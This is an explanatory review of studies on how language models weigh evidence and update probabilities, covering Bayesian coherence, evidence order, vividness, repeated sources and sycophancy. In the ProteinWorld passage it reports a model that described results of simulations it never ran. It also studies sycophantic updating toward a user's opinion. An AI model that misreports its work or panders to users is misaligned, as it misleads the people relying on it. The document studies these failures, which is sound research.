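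A high coefficient doesn't mean that updates are the right size, because a model that made every update half as large as it should be would still score a perfect 1. To measure size, the researchers also reported the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones. The slope should be 1, but it was between 0.30 and 0.48 in the ten models they list, and mostly closer to 1 in larger models. The researchers could not explain this under-updating, but they found that the slope was lower when the evidence was less probable. They suggest that the gap arises because their evidence sentences are much less probable than the names.

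Measurement noise may explain some of the under-updating. The probability of a whole sentence depends on its exact wording, which adds noise to the expected update and so flattens the slope. If a model updated perfectly and all the scatter came from this noise, the slope would equal the square of the correlation. For the largest Qwen model, that would be 0.55, not far above the actual 0.48. Noise could therefore account for most of that model's shortfall, although the scatter may have other causes.

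These were also base models, text predictors that had not been trained further to act as assistants. The paper contrasts its result with an earlier finding by Fluri and colleagues that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' theorem than GPT-3.5.

Model size made no clear difference in an experiment with coin flips. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave open-weight models a list of past flips and measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters learned about equally well from the flips, though the largest seemed slightly worse in one test. The coherence coefficient, however, was 0.51 for a small Pythia model and 0.68 for the 12-billion-parameter one, possibly because knowing what "social observers" suggests about an author takes knowledge of the world, which larger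 models have more of, while counting flips does not.

Before seeing any flips, the models favoured heads, often giving it a probability of 60% to 80%. Telling a base model the coin's bias made little difference. Showing the models flips helped much more, and even three flips brought their estimates noticeably closer to the true bias. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from bad priors.

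However, the researchers also showed models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. To match the models' answers, they had to multiply the counts of earlier heads and tails by a factor γ at every new flip. A Bayesian who assumes the coin never changes would have a γ of 1, but the fitted values ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The models therefore gave recent flips more weight than that Bayesian would.

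With a γ of 0.31, the Gemma model gives the latest flip 69% of the total weight. The Mistral model, with a γ of 0.91, gives it 9%, while an ordinary Bayesian who had seen 50 flips would give the next one about 2%. However many flips a model sees, they count for no more than 1/(1 − γ) flips, which is about 1.4 for Gemma and 11 for Mistral. These models therefore overreact to a single flip, which is weak evidence, and underreact to a long series, which is strong evidence. Discounting old flips was reasonable in this test, because the coin did change.

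Training a model to follow instructions had no consistent effect on the discount. Gupta and colleagues describe instruction-tuned models as generally forgetting faster. This was true of Llama 3.1 8B, whose γ fell from 0.88 to 0.47, but γ rose from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral 7B.

Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger models gave much more rational answers to ten questions about beliefs, taken from psychology experiments. Rational answers were about 41 percentage points more common in newer models than in older ones, and about 24 points more common in larger models than in smaller ones of the same generation. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to each of the ten questions, while Gemini 1.0 Pro did so for two.

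One of the questions was the engineers-and-lawyers problem that Kahneman and Tversky used to show base-rate neglect. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer in all 100 runs, and Claude 3 Opus never did. The questions are among the best known in psychology, and the prompts stayed close to the original wording, so newer models may have learned the answers from their training text. On the forecasting task, which is harder to memorize, GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 despite scoring slightly higher on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller model, so size could explain the result, but it still shows that a higher benchmark score does not guarantee better updating.

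### Reasoning before answering

Letting a model reason before it answers makes a much clearer difference than model size, at least when the problem states how strong the evidence is. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests this with ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds in which a model must work out which of eight fictional classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the prior and all the probability distributions needed to interpret an experiment. The model then chooses an experiment, sees the result and updates its probabilities, up to six times. It can't rely on knowledge of real proteins, because an LLM invented the names and the researchers randomized the probabilities.

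Without reasoning, all five models gave the true class a final probability at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, while weaker models did no better than guessing.

The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact posterior when it was switched on, however many experiments they had seen. Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout. The models set up Bayes' theorem correctly, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. The same models were tested with and without reasoning, so the improvement can't come from extra knowledge or size. They are fairly small, with 26 to 35 billion parameters, so this ability does not require a frontier model.

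Reasoning was not enough in a harder version of ProteinWorld, where the likelihoods had no exact formula and the model had to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but could not run code, so it made rough approximations or reported results from simulations it had never run. When the researchers let it use Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

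Reasoning also helped when models had to supply the likelihoods themselves. In a game of Twenty Questions about animals, the researchers compared each model's posterior with the one implied by its own judgments of how well each animal fitted each answer. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen et al., 2026) made a similar comparison with four fixed hypotheses, but in Twenty Questions the hypotheses could change during the game. Reasoning brought all three models much closer to consistency, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. Like other tests of coherence, this one can't show whether the judgments were right.

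Consistency also depends on whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. The researchers asked three models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film reaching different review scores. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in over half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30. If a study collects probabilities from before and after the news in separate conversations, some of the apparent reaction to the news may therefore be this inconsistency.

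Reasoning has helped less when models have to judge real evidence for themselves. In EvolveCast, small models tracked the crowd poorly with or without reasoning training. He et al. found that reasoning without new evidence tended to push forecasts further in the direction they already leaned. In the biochemical experiments, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other three models reasoned before each choice and still overreacted to the results. These models are more capable than the ones that solved ProteinWorld, so the task probably explains the difference. ProteinWorld gave the models the probability of each result under each hypothesis, while in the biochemical experiments they had to work out for themselves how much a handful of results could show.

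## Does evidence count for more because it comes last?

A recency effect could make models overreact to news, since the latest report often comes at the end of the prompt. Karkar and Chopra gave this explanation when headlines about record highs reversed a correct forecast. But the last report in a series of dated news is usually also the most informative, so even a model that weighed every report correctly would seem to favour late evidence. EvolveCast's test with accumulated news doesn't separate position from novelty either, because it changed how much news the models read, not its order. A test of order has to rearrange the same items, keeping each item's date, and compare the final probabilities.

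### Moving one result through a list

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether the position of evidence matters, using biology experiments. They showed models ten published results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true, for example that a drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. One of the ten results strongly supported the hypothesis. The researchers put it first, fourth, seventh or tenth and filled the other places with the same neutral results in the same order. They did this for 256 hypotheses in each of three fields.

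The table shows how much more the supporting result counted when it came first than it did on average in the three later places. The difference is in decibans, and every ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. The last column converts the difference into a probability, assuming the model would answer 50% when the result came in a later place. Ibis0 is a set of Qwen3 models that the researchers trained on this task.

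| Model | Advantage of first place (decibans) | Answer with the result first |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | 48.4% |

The four models with positive values gave earlier evidence more weight, which is a primacy effect rather than a recency effect. Claude Opus 5 and the reasoning version of Ibis0 gave later evidence slightly more weight, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the advantage of evidence that came first by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0.

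Averaging the later places could hide a special advantage for the last one. If only the tenth place had an advantage, a third of that advantage would show up in the average. An advantage of 0.8 decibans in tenth place could therefore account for Claude Opus 5's whole shift, but it would move a probability of 50% by just under five points, which is still small. Both commercial models made larger updates than the outcomes justified, although noise in their answers may account for some of this. So a model can overreact to evidence even when the position of the evidence has little effect on its estimate.

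The other nine results were neutral, however, and a recency effect might appear only when late evidence contradicts early evidence. Igoe and colleagues paired supporting results with equally strong opposing ones, but averaged the two orders to cancel any order effect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) kept the orders apart. It gave models balanced evidence for and against what they already believed, and they generally stayed closer to that belief when the supporting evidence came first, which is another primacy effect. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a model estimated an unknown function from a few data points, and its final estimates depended on the order of the points. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, gave the same final estimates in any order. This shows that order affects the model's estimates, but not that later evidence counts for more.

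Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, separated the effect of a document's position from the effect of labels that presented it as new. She gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small open-weight model, an older official guideline and a newer team update that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". She swapped the order of the documents to measure the effect of position. She also swapped which document recommended which word, to separate the effect of the labels from any bias the model had toward one of the words. This made four prompts for each pair of words.

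The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the experiment. If the two words were otherwise evenly matched, coming first would raise a word's probability to between 54% and 71%, depending on the phrasing. The effect was strongest in a version where the documents were identical except for the recommended word. When the documents' text also stressed their source, source mattered about four times as much as position. The newer document was always the less official one, so Fitch's design can't show whether novelty or authority was responsible for the effect of source. It does show that a researcher could easily mistake the effect of a label like "update" for an effect of position.

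### Answering after each item or once at the end

The effect of evidence order on people's judgments depends partly on when they have to answer. The best-known account is Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues write in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the model predicts people who give a probability after every item will anchor on their current belief and adjust it for the new item. The adjustment depends on the anchor, and Ibrahim and Shehata write in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that negative information lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, while positive information raises it less.

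In its simplest form, with beliefs and the strength s of an item both between 0 and 1, the model is:

after a favourable item: new belief = old belief + s × (1 − old belief)

after an unfavourable item: new belief = old belief − s × old belief

Suppose someone starts at 50% and receives one favourable and one unfavourable item, each with a strength of 0.4. If the favourable item comes first, the belief rises to 70% and then falls to 42%. If it comes last, the belief falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. A Bayesian who went from 50% to 70% would return to 50% after an equally strong opposing item. The final beliefs under the two orders differ by the product of the two strengths, here 0.16, whatever the starting belief. When both items point the same way, the order makes no difference.

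Experiments with people partly support the idea that evidence counts for more when it comes last. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found this recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and a larger effect when the conflicting items were further apart. The effect persisted after training designed to help participants understand the task.

When people answer only once, at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn predict primacy for short and simple tasks, because people anchor on the first item and adjust too little for the rest. For complex tasks, they predict recency whether people answer after each item or only at the end, because combining everything at the end strains memory and people fall back on updating item by item. According to Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), Hastie and Park predict nearly the reverse, with judgments formed as information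 arrives tending to show primacy and judgments from memory tending to show recency.

Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, compared two ways of answering in a criminal case with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Among people who gave a probability of guilt after every item, the average final estimate was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Among people who answered only after each full set, the order made no significant difference, contrary to Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks.

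The people who answered after every item also rated how probable that item would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. Their estimates of the probability of guilt broadly matched what Bayes' theorem gives from those ratings. This suggests the order affected how strong each item seemed more than how people combined it with their earlier belief.

Giving a language model ten articles in a single prompt resembles answering at the end, while asking it for a new forecast after each article in a conversation resembles answering step by step. The model's earlier answers then remain in the prompt and could act as anchors.

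Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, tested whether query timing affects models as it affects people. Many of the models had biases in the opposite direction from people's. The biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors, so further progress may not remove them.

If the human pattern is the one Hogarth and Einhorn predict for short tasks, the opposite is primacy when a model answers after every item and recency when it answers once at the end. That recency would be a problem for forecasts made from a single prompt, where the model answers only at the end. But the models that Igoe and colleagues and Fitch tested also answered once, at the end, and most showed primacy or no clear effect. The direction therefore probably depends on the task as well as on when the model answers.

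Evidence from longer interactions is mixed too. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), GPT and Gemini models repeatedly chose between options and saw the results. Their choices depended heavily on the latest outcome and hardly at all on earlier ones, whereas people drew on a longer stretch of experience. *AMEL* (2026) found no effect of position. It placed five turns leaning towards "no" at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn conversation about code review, and later judgments shifted by nearly the same amount each time (bias scores of −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38). That test used only two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B.

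### Why position affects a language model

Part of the explanation is how transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, process text. In each of many layers, they update their representation of each token using information from other tokens, a process called attention. A causal mask restricts each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. According to MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, Xinyi Wu and colleagues showed mathematically that this mask biases models towards the beginning of the input, and that adding layers strengthens the bias.

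To see why, suppose a text has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After one layer, the last token's representation is an equal mix of all three tokens, and the second token's is an equal mix of the first two. At the next layer, the last token therefore takes in the first one again indirectly, through the second. After two layers, the first token accounts for 61% of the last token's representation and the last token for only 11%. After three layers, the first accounts for 79% and the last for 4%. Real models learn where to direct their attention and carry each token's own content forward, both of which can weaken the imbalance.

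Position encodings, which represent where each token is in the text, can counter the bias towards the beginning. Some encodings link words more strongly to nearby words, and because the model produces its answer after the prompt, the nearby words are those at the end. Wu and colleagues found that these encodings reduce the bias towards the beginning, though less so in models with many layers. Training data can create further biases towards the beginning or the end.

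Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, showed that the training task alone can determine which end of the text a model favours. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, as people do, while those that had to recall only the last few words remembered the end best. Training on both tasks made the GPT-2 models good at both ends and worse in the middle. The Llama model trained on both tasks recalled nearly everything, but it tended to start its recall from either end of the list.

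The primacy effect also depended on the architecture. It appeared in an older type of network that also reads from left to right, but not in T5, which reads its input in both directions. In transformers, the first token often receives a large share of the attention, a pattern called an attention sink. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers that had these sinks, the primacy effect disappeared and recall of the full list got worse, but recall of the last few words hardly changed.

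Late text also gains an advantage over early text as the prompt gets longer. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models by placing a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. The models' context windows, the most text each can take in at once, ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the input filled up to half the window, the models did best with the passage at either end. Beyond that, accuracy fell to the level of the middle or below for passages at the beginning, but held up for passages at the end.

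A model that reads a few headlines is far from that limit. Ten snippets might take up a thousand tokens, less than 1% of a 128,000-token window, so a full window can't explain the result of Karkar and Chopra's test. But an agent that collects documents for hours could fill its window and then rely on recent evidence because it can no longer find the rest.

### Finding an item, choosing an option and weighing evidence

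Much of the research on position measures whether a model can find a piece of information, not how much weight the model gives it. A model can find every article in its prompt and still weigh them badly. Veseli and colleagues asked models both to find a fact and to reason from it. When a model had found the fact, its reasoning was much less sensitive to position. Most of the position effect in reasoning therefore came from failures to find the information, so forecasts made from a short prompt should largely avoid this effect.

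Even in retrieval, late text doesn't always have the advantage. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in every model it tested, earlier items interfered with recall of later ones more than the reverse, whereas in people later items usually interfere more. A model with this problem might report an old poll figure instead of the latest one, and so underreact to the new poll. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested recall with sequences of random tokens and found that the bias toward early or late positions differed between models.

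Choosing between listed options is a different task, because a tiny preference can decide the answer. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three older models to choose between similar résumés or between wall colours for a child's room. The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. With little randomness in their answers, they chose colours almost entirely by position. With more randomness and many repetitions, they showed a significant preference for one colour in 8 of 12 sets of comparisons, a preference that position had overridden when randomness was low.

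We can infer little from a reversed choice about how much the probability changed. If moving an option from second place to first raises a model's probability that it is the better one from 49% to 51%, the model's choice reverses, but a forecaster would barely notice the change.

*Tampered ML* (2026) found a similar inconsistency in newer models asked to tell an original machine-learning experiment from a copy with a planted flaw. When a model was right in only one of the two orders, it was often the order with the original first. The models were not just guessing in those cases. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, explained the flaw in 92% of its correct answers. Order may affect whether a model notices or acts on a problem, which could matter for forecasts if one article undermines another.

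Experiments that gave models the same evidence in different orders bear most directly on forecasts, and they don't support a general recency effect. Gupta and colleagues found that small models gave extra weight to recent coin flips, but the coin's bias had changed halfway through, so some extra weight was justified. Among the models Igoe and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5 showed the clearest preference for later evidence, a shift of only 0.27 decibans. Moving the S&P 500 forecast from 34% to 54% took 3.6 decibans, more than thirteen times as much. The two studies used different models, and nobody has yet tested the S&P headlines in reverse order, but order alone is unlikely to explain a change of that size.

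## Do vivid, speculative or repeated reports count for more than they show?

If order does little to explain the change in the S&P 500 forecast, the headlines' excited tone or their number might explain it. Models learn from what people write, so if people give striking reports too much weight, models might too. Many psychologists have argued that people do this, though the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests.

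### Vividness in human judgment

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words that start with a given letter. In another study, people heard a list of names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had more names on the list, 80 out of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

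Neither study gave people a vivid report and measured how far it moved their probability of an event. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that an accident seems more likely after we pass an overturned car, and a nuclear war after we watch a film about one, but they did not test these examples. They also base their explanation on how easily people recall things. A model does not have to recall headlines that are in its prompt, so ease of recall may matter more for what it learned in training, where plane crashes get far more coverage than safe landings.

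Other psychologists compared case histories with statistics. In *Popular induction*, Nisbett, Borgida and colleagues (1982) reviewed studies of how people explain someone's behaviour and found little support for the view that they use statistics on how most others behave. The paper *Beyond the obvious* cites a 1977 study by Borgida and Nisbett as evidence that vivid information carries disproportionate weight. As with base-rate neglect, though, people may seem swayed by a case only because they give the statistic too little weight.

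Experiments that varied vividness more directly gave mixed results. Taylor and Thompson reviewed them in 1982 and called the effect "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, reported that vividness often had no effect on attitudes but could make them either more or less favourable.

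Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages were more persuasive than plain ones on average, by 0.31 standard deviations for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions. An effect of 0.31 means about 62% of people who received the vivid message were more favourable than the average person who received the plain one.

This may be an overestimate, because the analysis excluded studies that reported a non-significant result without the figures needed to calculate its size. The vivid versions also often included a photograph or a personal story, which can add information as well as vividness. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions, so they don't show how much vividness changes a probability estimate. An advertisement, for example, can make people like a product more without making claims about it seem more likely to be true.

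### The same facts in different words

A clean test for language models would use two versions of a report that have the same likelihood ratio and differ only in drama or incidental detail. Suppose a minister has a 10% chance of resigning, and three regional party leaders are three times as likely to call for the minister to go if a resignation is coming than if it isn't. The plain version reports the call. The dramatic version says the three leaders "turned on" the "embattled" minister and spoke in driving rain. Either version should raise the probability to 25%. If a model answers 25% to the plain version and 35% to the dramatic one, it has treated the drama as further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

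Wording can carry information about the source, so researchers would have to choose the wording by coin toss and tell the model they had done so.

They would also need reports that point the other way. If dramatic writing makes a model give evidence more weight, a dramatic account of colleagues supporting the minister should lower the forecast probability of resignation more than a plain account does. If it lowers the probability less, the dramatic style is raising the forecast regardless of what the report shows, which is a different error. Placing the dramatic report at different points in a series of plain ones would show whether its effect depends on when it arrives.

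No study appears to have isolated vividness in this way in a language model's sequential forecasts. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models for a family of "Information Processing & Salience" biases, but measured it by reordering the options. Changing the order changed the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B.

Huang and colleagues addressed vividness only in a later stage, when they looked for the biases in the models' internal activations. In the prompts, they told the models that "vivid, recent, or emotionally striking" events are easier to recall. In one version they added that such events often feel more likely than they are, and in the other that ease of recall is a poor guide to likelihood. They did not vary how vivid the events in the tasks were.

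*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) studied which information 13 models treat as important by asking them for summaries of between 10 and 200 words and recording what they kept as the limit shrank. The models' choices matched experts' ratings of importance only weakly, so models may not prioritize a passage that a researcher finds striking.

In the study's summaries of clinical trials, the models named the condition being treated even when they had only 10 words, but they mostly left out the study design and the statistical significance of the results until they had 100 words or more. The study did not measure probabilities, but a forecasting system that summarizes articles before using them could similarly keep a striking claim and lose the facts needed to judge it.

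*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave models the same new observations either as a total or listed one by one. The total moved their estimates more. For Qwen3-32B, the slope measuring the response to the new evidence was 0.45 to 0.51 for the total and 0.22 to 0.27 for the list. Research on case histories would suggest the opposite, that individual cases have more influence than a statistic, although neither the total nor the list was vivid in the way a case history can be.

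The smaller models in that study also responded too little to the amount of evidence. They treated a summary of 8 observations as if it contained about 12 to 19, and a summary of 64 as if it contained about 45 to 72. Eight times as much evidence received only 2.5 to 4 times as much weight. The estimates are imprecise, but they fit the view that models' updates depend too little on the strength of the evidence.

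### Speculation and hearsay

Speculation should usually move a forecast less than an established fact. Suppose a fact has a 50% chance of being true if a claim is true and a 5% chance if the claim is false. Learning the fact has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises a belief in the claim from 50% to 91%. Now suppose that we only hear of the fact from an informant who is right 80% of the time. The chance of hearing the report if the claim is true is

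0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

and the chance of hearing it if the claim is false is

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23

The ratio is now about 2.2, so the belief should rise only to 68%. Relying on an informant who is wrong one time in five cuts the update by more than half.

The models in Jhang's experiment discounted hearsay much less. When Jhang presented a sentence as something learned, Qwen3-8B moved its estimates by an average of 18.9 points in the expected direction. When "someone said" the same thing, it moved them 1.7 points (9%) less. Through a commercial service, the same model moved its estimates 18.7 points for the learned version and 3.8 points (20%) less for the hearsay version.

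In the example above, a discount of about 20% would be appropriate for an informant who is right 94% of the time. That seems reasonable for Jhang's sentences, which describe everyday scenes, but it would be far too small for a rumour about tariffs like the one in Karkar and Chopra's example. The models may discount rumours more heavily than casual remarks, but the experiment did not test this. In seven configurations, the "someone said" wording also made the models more likely to move in the wrong direction, so the models were not simply scaling down their response.

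### More articles, higher forecasts

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang measured how news articles changed forecasts on 500 resolved questions from prediction platforms. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. A search system found news from before the forecast date and kept the articles it rated as relevant. Only 15% of the events happened.

The average forecast was 20% when the system kept no articles and 46% when it kept three to five. This gap probably overstates the effect of the articles, because the two groups contained different questions. Qwen averaged 33% over all 500 questions with the search turned off, so the questions without relevant news may have been about events that it already considered unlikely. Comparing forecasts on the same questions with and without news avoids this problem.

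| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, without news | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen, with news | 49% | 0.250 |
| Hermes, without news | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes, with news | 48% | 0.226 |
| Always answering 15% | 15% | 0.127 |

Both models did worse with news, and neither ever did as well as a forecaster who gave every event a 15% chance. Market prices scored 0.074.

Almost all of Qwen's loss of accuracy came from a general rise in its forecasts. The Brier score is the square of the average gap between forecasts and outcomes plus the variance of those gaps. Qwen's forecasts were on average 18 points too high without news and 34 points too high with it, which added 0.083 to the score, about nine-tenths of the total increase. The articles did contain some useful information, since they made Qwen slightly better at telling events that happened from events that did not. If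 we pick one of each at random, the chance that Qwen gave the event that happened a higher probability rose from 71% to 72%.

When Lu and Zhang added five articles to each question, average forecasts rose by 3 to 7 points, even though the articles were balanced. The largest rise was in a version of Qwen whose prompt stressed base rates and told it to discount speculative coverage. Forecasts from two runs of the same system differed by an average of 6 points, but these random differences should mostly cancel out over 500 questions, so even a 3-point average rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

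Newspapers may write more about events that are about to happen, so coverage can be real evidence. Here, though, the researchers added the articles whatever the outcome, so their existence was not evidence about it, and the models had no way to detect this. The rise could therefore be a reasonable inference from the amount of coverage, or models could assign a higher probability to an event the more text they read about it. Lu and Zhang lean towards the second explanation and suggest that the model treats any evidence on the topic as strong.

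A small error of this kind grows with the number of articles. If a model gave each of five uninformative articles a likelihood ratio of 1.14 instead of 1, its estimate would rise from 33% to 49%, as Qwen's did. After one article, the estimate would be only 36%, which would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Changing the named publisher made almost no difference to Qwen's forecasts. The researchers gave it the same fabricated articles supporting "yes", attributed to major news agencies, to obscure websites or to the outlets most common in their collection. The forecasts rose by 21.5, 21.2 and 21.4 percentage points, respectively. If a report from a trusted agency has a likelihood ratio of 9 and one from an obscure site has a ratio of 1.5, the agency's report should raise a 10% forecast to 50%, while the obscure site's should raise it to 14%.

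However, the system summarized the articles before making its forecasts, and the summaries may have left out the publisher. The fault would then lie in the system's design, not in how the model weighs sources. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claimed source does change how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the text confirms the attribution.

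### Counting one source several times

Five reports of one event are not five independent pieces of evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates this with a man who buys two newspapers. If both papers based their stories on the same news agency's report, he has more evidence than if he had bought two copies of one paper, but less than if the papers had investigated separately.

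Suppose the probability of a resignation is 10%, and each of five articles, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the articles are independent, the probability rises to 25% after the first and 96% after all five. If the last four merely copy the first, they would have appeared whether or not the first was right. Their likelihood ratio, given the first, is therefore 1, and the probability should stay at 25%. A model that counts all five separately would wrongly put it at 96%.

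Most news falls between these extremes. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide when each is right 65% of the time. The correlation in the table measures how strongly the reports tend to be right or wrong together. The last column applies their figures to a starting belief of 50%.

| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability after three reports |
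|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Even a modest correlation removes much of the value of the extra reports. Shao and colleagues also cite a formula by Clemen and Winkler for sources whose errors follow a bell curve. If k sources have errors with correlation ρ, their worth in independent sources is:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, a thousand such sources would be worth less than 1.7 independent ones.

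In *Attribution Theory and Judgment under Uncertainty*, Fischhoff describes a finding by Kahneman and Tversky that people were more confident in a prediction when they thought their clues were redundant than when they thought them independent, even though independent clues justify more confidence. Redundant clues may seem more convincing because they tend to agree.

Some language models can combine reports correctly when told how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues told four models how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source were correlated. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities when the reports were independent, even without special instructions.

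Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did much worse when each source's reports were copies. Telling it to count each source only once cut its mean squared error by 0.030, so its typical error without that instruction must have been at least 17 percentage points. Double counting the copies would explain why the instruction helped.

A forecaster has to infer how correlated news articles are from signs such as a shared quotation or a credit to the same agency. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence. But noticing a shared source may not be enough. Shao and colleagues cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which models recognized such cues but did not always use them.

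Repetition can outweigh credibility. Jhang cites a study by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals or social media, but reversed that preference when the less credible claim appeared several times. The reversal could be reasonable if the repetitions were independent confirmations, but copies of one post should add almost no weight to its claim.

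The same problem can arise when a system collects forecasts from several AI agents and treats their agreement as confirmation. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that three agents may provide much less than three messages' worth of independent information if they share a model family or search the same collection of documents. If all three read the same mistaken article, they may well make the same wrong forecast.

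## When the evidence is what the user says

A user's opinion is evidence too. Users often know things a model doesn't, so a model that ignored everything they said would update too little. Sycophantic updating is the opposite error, in which the model moves further towards the user's view than the user's opinion justifies as evidence.

Suppose a model gives a claim a 30% chance, and the user says it is true. On such questions this user is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which raises the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so the model should move to 50%. If it moves to 80%, it has applied a ratio of about 9.3, which is four times the correct ratio and would be right for a user who is correct about 90% of the time.

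Some measures of sycophancy also count the justified part of the movement. *Pander Score* (2026) defines sycophancy as how closely a model's expressed credence follows its user's. A model scores about zero if it gives the same answer whatever the user believes, so the correct move from 30% to 50% would count as pandering. Counting how often a model abandons a right answer has a different flaw. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) points out that credible evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer, and that a model that follows it is not being irrational.

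### Separating sycophancy from rational deference

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to measure only the part of a model's update that goes beyond what the evidence justifies. They asked models for the probability of an outcome X, the probability of X given some evidence E, and the probabilities of E if X is true and if X is false. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate the posterior from the prior and the two likelihoods, and compared it with the one the model gave.

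The researchers asked for the stated posterior in three ways. An "abstract" prompt told the model to suppose that E happens. A second prompt said that someone with a common first name believes X because of E, and a third replaced the name with "I". The last two prompts contain the same opinion and reason, so any difference between the posteriors they produce comes from the opinion being the user's.

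The roughly 1,000 cases covered three tasks: predicting how a partial conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour was socially acceptable. For the first two, a GPT-5 model wrote the evidence, such as a statement that both sides in a negotiation are willing to compromise. For the third, the evidence was the country where the behaviour took place.

The table gives the typical factor by which an opinion multiplied the model's odds, taking the paper's logarithms as natural ones.

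| Model | Third party's opinion, compared with none | User's opinion, compared with a third party's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

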